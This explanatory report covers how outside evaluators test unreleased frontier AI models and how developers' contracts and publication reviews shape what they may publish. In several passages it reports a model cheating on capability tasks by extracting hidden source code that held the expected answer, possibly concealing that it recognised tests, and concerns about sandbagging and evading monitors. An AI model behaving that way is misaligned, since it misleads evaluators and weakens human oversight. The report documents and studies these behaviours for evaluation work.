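# Developer review of outside evaluators' reports on unreleased AI models

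## How outside testing of unreleased models works

Companies that build the most capable AI systems often let outside organizations test a new model before release. The testers usually work under confidentiality agreements, and the company usually reads their findings first. What the public learns depends on both the tests and the terms under which testers may write about them.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. During training, the company building the model, called the developer, saves versions of it called checkpoints. An early checkpoint can lack abilities that the finished model has, so it matters which one a tester gets. Testing before release is called pre-deployment evaluation, and an outside organization that does it is called a third-party evaluator. The evaluator normally signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not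 to reveal confidential information.

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes their tests and safeguards. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for instance, OpenAI says that it treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High capability" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and that none of them reaches its High threshold for AI self-improvement. A system card is the developer's own document, including the parts about outside evaluators' results.

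Outsiders can test an unreleased model only with the developer's consent. The nonprofit METR lists fifteen AI model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks twelve as partnerships with the developer. In the other three, METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen after their release and without the companies' involvement.

### Why developers let outsiders in

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that outside testers catch blind spots and protect a developer against confirming its own beliefs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds another reason. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. So it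 shows the private material to evaluators and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. If that is the purpose, readers rely on the evaluator's text in place of evidence they will never see, so any power the developer has over that text is important.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, holds that outside assessment complements internal safety work but does not replace it. It also notes that few organizations can yet carry out such assessments rigorously and securely. The assessments have no technical standards, so results from different assessors are hard to compare.

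In the United States the practice is largely voluntary. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the White House favors letting the industry police itself. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies do is good but rests only on "their goodwill".

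### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), formerly ARC Evals, is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California (METR, 2024). It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. SecureBio works on biological risk and built the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI has used as an outside measure of its models. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests what models can do in offensive cybersecurity.

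OpenAI works with two government evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department.

Public money pays for the two government bodies. The private evaluators disagree on whether to take money from the companies they test. METR gets most of its funding from donations, including some from the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It does accept model access and what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text developers use to measure model usage), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

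Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in established industries, and it generally asks its clients for the market price. To guard against conflicts of interest, it refuses payment that depends on the outcome, accepts no separate grants or investments from a company it tests, and keeps staff who have a financial interest in that company off the evaluation.

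OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation in cash, credits for using its models, or both. It never makes payment depend on results, and some assessors decline the offer. OpenAI counts usage credits as compensation, whereas METR accepts free tokens and describes itself as uncompensated. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. When Anthropic announced the deal, it conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

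Evaluators that refuse money from developers can still have other ties to them, because the field is small and people move around in it. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

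### Three kinds of assessment

OpenAI sorts its outside assessments into independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing. The three types differ in who designs the test and who describes the result.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods and draws its own conclusions about what a model can do. OpenAI arranged independent evaluations of GPT-5 that covered long-running autonomous work, scheming, deception, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. It gave the teams early checkpoints and some of its own results. Some teams also received versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. Reading the chain of thought can reveal sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

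A methodology review examines the developer's experiments instead of running new ones. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained versions of the model for harmful tasks to learn how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such work, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with assessors and collecting their recommendations. Some of these changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded in its paper and system card which ones it adopted and why it rejected the rest. The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviewers who only read about a test cannot catch mistakes that show up when someone runs it.

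Expert probing relies on specialists' judgment. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try biological scenarios they had devised on a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. The experts then completed surveys scoring how much the model would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. OpenAI reported the exercise in its system cards.

An independent evaluator may have its own report to publish, while a surveyed expert supplies material for the developer's account. Some outside work tests a developer's defenses rather than a new model. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

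### From test run to public page

The developer first decides which checkpoint to share with outside evaluators, with which safeguards, for how long and with how much background information. When METR's predecessor tested GPT-4, OpenAI provided several early versions but not the final one, and the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks). OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had improvements relevant to the abilities being tested.

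Access was wider three years later, when METR (2026) received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, along with a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and written answers to a questionnaire about risk. More recently, METR had narrower access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. It used an early snapshot through an API, a connection for sending the model requests from outside. METR (2026) dated its observations September 23 and published them on November 9. For its broader view, METR refers readers to a separate assessment that drew on much more internal information.

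The evaluator then tests the model, and problems at this stage can make the evaluator rely on the developer. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded the affected attempts.

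METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The Mythos 5.2 summary also relies partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Developers therefore have a second way to influence an evaluation, through what they tell the evaluator during testing. This influence can be benign, and METR praised OpenAI for disclosing internal incidents. But the evaluator has limited means of checking what the developer tells it.

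It helps to have more than one evaluator. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. Apollo Research, which also had early access, found that the model stated far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model may recognize tests less often, or it may recognize them but say so less often. The second possibility would weaken METR's reason for reassurance.

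Developers commonly see the results before the public does. For the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote private reports for the participating companies, then asked them to approve the non-public information it wanted to use, and then prepared a public report. A company that has seen the private findings can correct errors, supply missing context or fix the problems found. In this pilot, a company could also leave the assessment without the public being told (a "silent exit").

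Publication review follows: the developer reads the draft, with whatever powers the contract gives it. These powers vary a great deal, even for one evaluator:

- For the Frontier Risk Report, METR sent the companies a courtesy draft a week ahead, as a notice and not as a request for approval.
- For its assessment of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so.
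- For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.
- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review outright. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

A finding that passes review may appear in the evaluator's own report, the system card, or both. METR drafted the Mythos 5.2 summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording. The summary appeared first in Anthropic's system card, and METR then posted it on its own site.

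If no report is published, outsiders may never learn that a test took place, because the evaluator keeps the secret as carefully as the developer does. METR (2026) limits knowledge of an unreleased model, including which company built it, to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR also warns staff against confirming that it does *not* have access to something, since a denial also reveals information. These precautions are sensible, but they leave outsiders unable to count the unpublished reports.

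### Why METR does not call this oversight

In a short 2024 post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked readers not to regard GPT-4 or Claude as audited, because some people had come to believe that it was auditing the leading companies. Its early tests had been research collaborations, or informal pilots of what an audit might involve. METR worked under NDA and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform release decisions, and METR lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

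Two years later, access had improved, but METR repeated the warning. In a footnote to its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential information and would not judge conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It still called the exercise an excellent step forward. In the body of the report, METR added that no traditional pre-deployment test can establish whether a model has merely become better at evading its monitors, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

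In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto.

Even under better terms, an evaluation may not amount to an audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity while on METR's staff, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An auditor checks claims against a standard, but AI companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that somebody could cleanly verify or falsify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a company reports good scores on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training just taught the model to game the benchmark.

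## What the published terms say about publication

In November 2025, OpenAI attached three passages to its post on external testing, calling them "illustrative" excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The full contracts are not public, and one passage begins with an omission mark, so clauses that OpenAI left out could widen or narrow the ones it printed.

The passages seem to come from at least two different agreements. A publication clause and a confidentiality clause both bind a "Supplier" and protect "Confidential Information". A list of exceptions refers to a "Researcher", a "Receiving Party" and "Proprietary Information", and it modifies an earlier paragraph that OpenAI did not publish. Perhaps OpenAI uses supplier terms for evaluators it pays and researcher terms for the rest, but it has not explained the difference. The exceptions are the most generous part of the published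 text, and they may not apply to an evaluator with a supplier contract.

### The approval requirement

The publication clause lets the evaluator use "Supplier Work Product", presumably the results and other material it creates, for research, academic publication and education. Either the evaluator "retains" this right or OpenAI "licenses back" the right to the evaluator. OpenAI would need to license it back only if OpenAI owned the material, so under some contracts the evaluator apparently gives up ownership of its own test results.

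The right applies only if the use is not commercial, the use does not disclose OpenAI's Confidential Information without OpenAI's prior written agreement, and the evaluator submits the work to OpenAI and obtains written approval "prior to any publication or disclosure". A draft that contains no Confidential Information therefore still needs OpenAI's approval.

In the body of the post, OpenAI gives a narrower purpose for reviewing and approving publications, which is to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy. The clause does not hold OpenAI to that purpose. It lists no acceptable grounds for refusal, sets no deadline for an answer and provides no appeal. It also lacks the wording, found in many contracts, that bars a party from withholding consent unreasonably, though such wording may appear elsewhere in OpenAI's contracts. OpenAI does approve some publications, and it cites reports by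 METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after its review. But the clause as published would also let it refuse because it disliked a conclusion.

A smaller question is whether the ban on commercial use covers reports on paid evaluations. Apollo Research charges for its evaluations, and a report on a paid evaluation can advertise the evaluator as well as inform the public. OpenAI probably wants to stop evaluators from selling what they find, but the excerpt doesn't define "commercial".

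### What counts as confidential

Under the publication clause, unreleased models, their outputs, and any work product the evaluator creates or discovers by using them are confidential. A model counts as unreleased if the general public cannot use it on the date the evaluator proposes to publish. A launch can therefore change whether a result is confidential. But the definition also includes "versions and snapshots" of models, so an early checkpoint stays confidential if OpenAI releases only a later version.

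The confidentiality clause is broader and protects nearly any information about OpenAI's business, products and research that the evaluator obtains through the work. It also protects the evaluator's work product, whichever model the evaluator tested. The evaluator must keep all of this in strict confidence and use it only to perform services for OpenAI. Exceptions cover information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator already had, or that it receives from someone entitled to share it. None of these helps much with a new test result unless OpenAI publishes the result itself.

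If both clauses belong to the same contract, the evaluator may publish its work product as long as it discloses no Confidential Information, yet all of its work product is Confidential Information. Read literally, the clauses prevent the evaluator from publishing any of it until OpenAI gives written permission. A court might decide that the specific clause on publication overrides the general one on confidentiality, but the evaluator would still need written approval.

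The terms of the agreement are also confidential. Without OpenAI's permission, an evaluator could not tell readers that OpenAI had the power to stop the report, and if OpenAI did stop it, the evaluator might be unable to explain why nothing was published. OpenAI clearly gives such permission at times, since METR has described the approval condition in its own reports. OpenAI has also made the three printed passages public itself, but the rest of each contract stays secret unless OpenAI agrees otherwise.

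The list of exceptions permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. But none of the printed passages allows an evaluator to volunteer even an alarming finding to a regulator. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy may fill part of this gap. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, OpenAI said the policy protects disclosures to agencies that enforce laws and regulations. It said the people protected from retaliation include research collaborators and suppliers with access to company systems. It is unclear whether the policy would override an evaluator's NDA.

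### The two-year limit and other exceptions

The list of exceptions frees an evaluator from confidentiality in several situations, and any one of them is enough:

- Two years have passed since the disclosure of the information, and the information is not a trade secret.
- The information appears in a noncommercial research or academic publication, and OpenAI has approved it in writing.
- The information appears in such a publication and results from a version of OpenAI's technology that is generally available to the public.
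- The information is public, or the evaluator already had it, received it from someone entitled to share it, or had people without access to OpenAI's secrets develop it independently.

The exception for generally available versions matters most to evaluators because it requires no approval. The publication clause in the supplier agreement has no equivalent exception.

The two-year limit does not apply to trade secrets, which OpenAI can keep confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes care to protect. The excerpt has no procedure for deciding whether a test result qualifies. The list also opens with the words "Without granting any right or license", so an evaluator may still need a license to use material that OpenAI owns, even after confidentiality ends.

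### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator receives an early checkpoint and the final version of a model on March 1, before a launch on March 15. The early checkpoint deceives users in 8 of 100 test conversations, and the final model in 3 of 100. The evaluator wants to publish both numbers because the drop could mean that later training fixed the problem or that the model learned to hide it. After launch, the evaluator reruns the test on the public model and again finds deception in 3 of 100 conversations.

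| Result | Launch day | A month later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint (8 in 100) | Needs OpenAI's approval | Needs approval | Supplier: needs approval. Researcher: probably free, unless it is a trade secret |
| Final model, before launch (3 in 100) | Supplier: needs approval. Researcher: unclear | No change | Supplier: needs approval. Researcher: probably free, unless it is a trade secret |
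| Released model, rerun (3 in 100) | No result yet | Supplier: unclear in the text, free by OpenAI's account. Researcher: free | No change |

The hardest case is the final model's result on launch day. If OpenAI releases exactly the version that the evaluator tested, that version is now generally available, and a researcher could argue that the exception covers the result even though the test took place before launch. But OpenAI says in its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute that results from the pre-deployment period require prior approval. Under that answer, the need for approval depends on when the test took place, while the contract excerpt refers only to the version.

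The researcher's argument also fails if OpenAI changes the model between the test and the launch. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro between its last safety evaluations and its release. If OpenAI made a similar change, the evaluator would have tested another unreleased snapshot.

The excerpted terms are the same after a month, but the facts may have changed. If OpenAI's system card includes the 3 in 100 figure, that figure is no longer confidential. A supplier would still need approval for a report of its own that used its work product. The evaluator has also had time to do the rerun.

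A researcher may publish the rerun in a noncommercial research paper without asking. In its survey answer, OpenAI extends this permission to evaluators in general, as long as they run their tests "independently on the deployed model". The supplier clauses are less clear. OpenAI has not published the definition of "Supplier Work Product", so an outsider cannot tell whether it includes a test that the evaluator repeats after its engagement ends. The evaluator may also have discovered before launch which kinds of conversation bring out the deception. The confidentiality clause restricts the *use* of confidential information as well as its disclosure, so OpenAI could object that the rerun exploits a confidential finding, though it may never have made such an objection.

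A rerun cannot replace everything the evaluator learned. The checkpoint's figure remains confidential, and so does the drop from 8 to 3, which was the reason for testing two versions. The evaluator also cannot repeat some experiments with ordinary customer access, because they require a helpful-only model or the raw chain of thought.

Neither supplier clause has an end date, so a supplier is in the same position after two years as on launch day. A researcher probably gains the right to publish both early results on March 1, two years after OpenAI disclosed the model. That date is uncertain because the evaluator, not OpenAI, produced the figure of 8 in 100, and the two years may not start when the model was disclosed. The exception for released technology expressly excludes results on unreleased versions, which suggests that its drafters considered such results confidential, but it does not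 settle when OpenAI "disclosed" them.

By then the finding would be mostly of historical interest. OpenAI answered three successive surveys between July 2025 and July 2026, each for a different model (o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5).

### OpenAI's newer agreements

OpenAI has since accepted better terms with some evaluators. In a November 16, 2026 post, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced pilots in which outside teams work inside the company. The teams come from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models).

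Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior. Transluce has "editorial control" over its report, but OpenAI may read it in advance and request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell the public if redactions meaningfully affect the conclusions. The 2025 excerpts contain no such right.

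The unredacted version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a redaction cannot hide a finding from the people who oversee safety at OpenAI. Disputes about redactions go first to OpenAI's executives and finally to the same committee. Transluce writes that OpenAI may "request" redactions, which leaves open whether Transluce could refuse one if the committee sided with the company.

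Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The one firm restriction is that Transluce is not allowed to publish results about such models. The 2025 publication clause let OpenAI permit exceptions in writing, but Transluce mentions no exception here. It also doesn't explain what happens if OpenAI later releases the model, which leaves a problem similar to that of the early checkpoint.

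The terms have also become less secret. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, and in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it says it is essential that it can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. The 2025 confidentiality clause would forbid this without OpenAI's consent.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators. Transluce's and Apollo's publication terms are clearly more open than those in the 2025 excerpts. But these are pilots with a few chosen partners, and OpenAI has not said whether it has revised its ordinary contracts for pre-deployment testing. METR still needed OpenAI's approval for its GPT-5.6 Sol report earlier in 2026.

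### What the developers told the Future of Life Institute

No other developer's contract language is available for a comparison like this, so the best substitute is a questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that has long pressed for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk. For its index, it asks companies which publication arrangements applied to outside tests of their most capable public model. A company can select several of these options:

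- Evaluators may publish without prior approval once the model is out.
- Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction.
- The company has committed in advance to reproduce an independent report, without redactions, in its model card (another name for a system card).
- The company publishes the report after review and possible redaction.
- The company provides its own summary of the findings.
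- The findings remain internal.

The most recent answers come from the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, for which the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) contains the December 2025 answers. The institute also published the responses it received for the July 2025 edition.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
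| OpenAI | Free publication of tests on the released model; approval for pre-release results; excerpts or summaries in OpenAI's own documents | No change | The same, and some findings remain internal |
| Anthropic | No response | Publication after review; Anthropic's own summary | No change |
| Google DeepMind | No response | Google DeepMind's own summary | No change |
| xAI | No outside testing | Publication after review | No response |
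| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Four arrangements, including reproduction without redactions | Publication without approval after release | No outside testing |
| Meta | No response | No response | Left this question blank |
| DeepSeek | No response | No response | No response |
| Alibaba | Not in the index | No response | No response |
| Mistral | Not in the index | Not in the index | No response |

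OpenAI gives by far the fullest answer. It writes that it publishes excerpts from evaluators' reports in its system cards and has the "final say" on what goes into them. It is normal for a company to control its own document, but OpenAI also requires approval before an evaluator publishes pre-release results elsewhere. It therefore controls what appears in both places on launch day, when most people read about a new model. OpenAI says it shows evaluators its summaries before release so they can confirm the facts. In the December answer, it also cited METR's statement that review had not changed the conclusions of the GPT-5 report.

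OpenAI's answers changed little over the year until 2026, when it selected "Findings remain internal". It explained that some evaluators prefer not to make their full findings public, citing some of the testing by the US and UK government institutes. If that is right, the developer is not always the one that wants secrecy. At the same time, OpenAI added the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio to METR as examples of evaluators that had published independently.

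Anthropic selected the same two options in both of its responses and added no explanation. One of them, publication after "review/possible redaction", could describe a company that may only remove trade secrets or one that may block the whole report. OpenAI selected it too, but explained that pre-release results require prior approval. Anthropic had a veto over METR's review of its Risk Report, but readers could not learn this from the survey. A developer that explains its terms can therefore look stricter than one that only selects an option. Anthropic's responses also predate the October 2026 agreement that lets METR's embedded team publish without a veto.

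Only Google DeepMind reported its own summary as the sole form of publication. It describes these summaries as "high level" and, like OpenAI, claims the final say over what appears in its model cards and technical reports. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the outside testers included Apollo Research and two security companies, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google DeepMind reported no arrangement under which they could publish their own findings on this model, though their contracts may not forbid it. For the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Future of Life Institute found that the company's own experts had also rated the severity of harms in the testers' material and written the reports internally, so the developer's staff decided both how serious a finding was and how to summarize it.

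xAI first said that it had commissioned no outside testing. In December 2025 it reported testing of Grok 4, under terms that let evaluators publish after review, but did not name the evaluators. Without names, nobody can look for their reports or ask them what the review involved. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so its current terms are unknown.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has given the most permissive answers, but they cover little actual testing. In July 2025, it was the only company to select reproduction of an independent report without redactions. It also wrote that it intended to share its model with evaluators, whom it declined to name, so it may have been describing plans. In December, it named one tester, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and said that evaluators could publish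 without approval after release. By the 2026 survey, Z.ai had commissioned no outside testing of its latest model, so the publication question no longer applied.

### Companies that gave no answer

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists responses from three of seven companies. Participation has since improved. Five of eight companies responded in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and five of nine completed the 2026 survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

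Meta took part for the first time in 2026. It named eight outside organizations that had worked on its model Muse Spark, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, but did not answer the question about publication. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta's own system card summarizes Apollo's findings. The system card is one way the results reached the public, but it doesn't show whether Apollo was free to publish them itself.

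The law does not force companies to fill these gaps. According to the Future of Life Institute, statutes in California, New York and Illinois require large developers releasing a new frontier model to summarize how involved third-party evaluators were. A developer could meet that requirement by naming its testers, without saying whether it could block their reports.

For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, the Future of Life Institute found no public mention of outside testing before release, so there may be no publication terms to disclose. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let others download their models, and that open models under independent scrutiny are a check on concentrated power. Mistral has a point about publication, because anyone can test a downloadable model and publish the results without signing a contract, as METR did with models from DeepSeek and Qwen.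 But those tests start only after release, when the developer can no longer recall downloaded copies.

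## Removing confidential material and correcting facts

A confidentiality and accuracy check is the narrowest form of publication review. The developer reads the evaluator's draft to look for factual errors and for information the developer shared in confidence. It can require the evaluator to remove confidential information, but the evaluator decides whether to correct any errors the developer points out. The evaluator also controls the report's conclusions and emphasis. OpenAI describes its own reviews this way, although its published contract terms allow it to do more.

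The developer has to help look for confidential material in the report because it often knows best what is sensitive. An evaluator might mention how fast an unreleased model answers, without realizing that a competitor could use the figure to estimate the model's size. Factual corrections are trickier. The developer usually knows its systems better than the evaluator does, but it also cares how the facts make it look and may regard an unfavorable judgment as a factual error.

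METR made minor edits for accuracy after the companies had read the courtesy draft of the Frontier Risk Report. An evaluator can therefore benefit from a developer's corrections without giving the developer a right to approve the text.

### Why METR accepts the check

METR thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with outsiders who will keep them confidential, and it calls a review for accidental leaks "very reasonable". Without assurance that the details would stay confidential, a developer would probably share less, and the evaluation would be worse.

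Some confidential details are also dangerous to publish. When OpenAI trained harmful versions of gpt-oss, it described the training data to outside reviewers in detail. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gave the public only a high-level account, because a detailed one could also instruct people who want to misuse such models. A reviewer who has read the full description could accidentally reveal part of it.

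METR also has its own precautions against leaks. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, trains new staff with mock questioning, and keeps a log of slips and near-misses. Staff who comment on a developer must use only public information. A short list of redactions by the developer therefore does not show that METR published nearly everything it knew, because METR may have left out a good deal before the developer saw the draft.

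METR also accepts a check on the private material because it wants to try out ways of doing third-party evaluation "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". It gives up little by doing so, since it remains free to publish the parts of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that depend only on information that is now public.

Confidentiality can weaken the analysis in ways that readers of the finished report cannot see, even if the developer never asks for a change to the text. A METR staff member who worked on the Frontier Risk Report wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, for months, only a "tiny silo" within METR could see and discuss all the information behind the report. When the companies had finished their redactions and the team could talk to more people, "a whole host of new considerations and framings" came up.

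### What OpenAI's review removed from the GPT-5 report

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, according to the list of reports in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had redacted:

- further details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
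- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1.

Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR (2025) also said in its later review of OpenAI's gpt-oss work that the GPT-5 report's conclusions and takeaways had not changed after publication review. Sato considered the process reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight.

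Two of the redactions concerned evidence that METR considered important. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) presents the assurance checklist and the automated review of GPT-5's reasoning as the evaluation's two advances in method. OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating.

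METR had seen the complete material, so removing some of it from the report gave METR no reason to change its mind. Readers, however, see fewer extracts and less of the checklist's wording, so they have less evidence to judge whether METR was right to be reassured. A statement that redactions left the conclusions unchanged is useful, but readers can't learn from it how much of the support for those conclusions they can still inspect.

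OpenAI had plausible grounds for the first two redactions. Competitors can learn from a model's raw reasoning, and answers to a checklist about training and testing could reveal unpublished methods. The reason for the third is less obvious, because METR wrote the interim report itself. Perhaps the context would have revealed something about OpenAI's preparations in the last week before release. Sato did not give reasons for the individual redactions or say how long they were.

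Even so, the list is more informative than the general statement METR later published for the Frontier Risk Report. METR said that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, it knew of none that were important to its conclusions. Companies had also removed some interesting supporting details, which METR did not list.

### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI tested whether a malicious actor could raise gpt-oss to "High" capability under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI trained harmful versions of the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and to do better at biology and hacking.

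According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), by Agarwal, Ahmad, Ai and colleagues, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine the method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues and private details of the training data and tests. They could also question the paper's authors for an hour.

OpenAI limited METR to recommending additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities (elicitation). Each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

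METR made 17 recommendations: seven on elicitation, six on additional tests, three on providing other information and one on reducing risk. It marked six as high-urgency. Several of these involved ProtocolQA, a test in which the model must find the error in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR therefore thought the ProtocolQA result might determine whether OpenAI classified a model as High.

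| METR's high-urgency recommendation | What OpenAI did | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA results are robust | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance, and reran all the models | Implemented |
| Train the model on data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors | Implemented |
| Show how scores change with more computing power at test time | Published a plot for one test | Implemented |
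| Clarify assumptions about attackers with few resources | Defined the attacker in the paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing | Implemented |
| Give clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and justify the use of ProtocolQA | Described a "holistic process" and explained what ProtocolQA adds | Partly addressed |

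METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. The most likely explanation is that they counted the request for clear criteria differently. OpenAI's model card lists clarifying the "preparedness criteria" among the recommendations it implemented, whereas METR gives it only partial credit. According to the card, which gives only combined figures for the three reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high-urgency.

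The two counts show why the evaluator should make the final decision in an accuracy check. OpenAI could have called METR's lower count a factual error, since OpenAI had edited the paper in response to the recommendation. But whether the edit was good enough is a matter of judgment, and METR published its own assessment alongside OpenAI's count.

### The deleted comparison

METR published its review in October 2025, more than two months after the release of gpt-oss. OpenAI's publication review led to one edit that METR considered material. METR's discussion of how OpenAI had followed up on the request for clear criteria originally mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this reference because it considers the contents of pre-release drafts confidential. METR removed it and disclosed the edit in a footnote, but did not change its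 conclusions.

There is a good case that this was ordinary confidentiality. OpenAI had shared the draft under an NDA so that reviewers could find its weaknesses. If researchers expect outsiders to publicize every difference between a draft and the final paper, they will share drafts later or with fewer people, and reviewers will have less chance to improve the work. OpenAI's stated reason also applies to all drafts, whether a comparison would embarrass or flatter the company.

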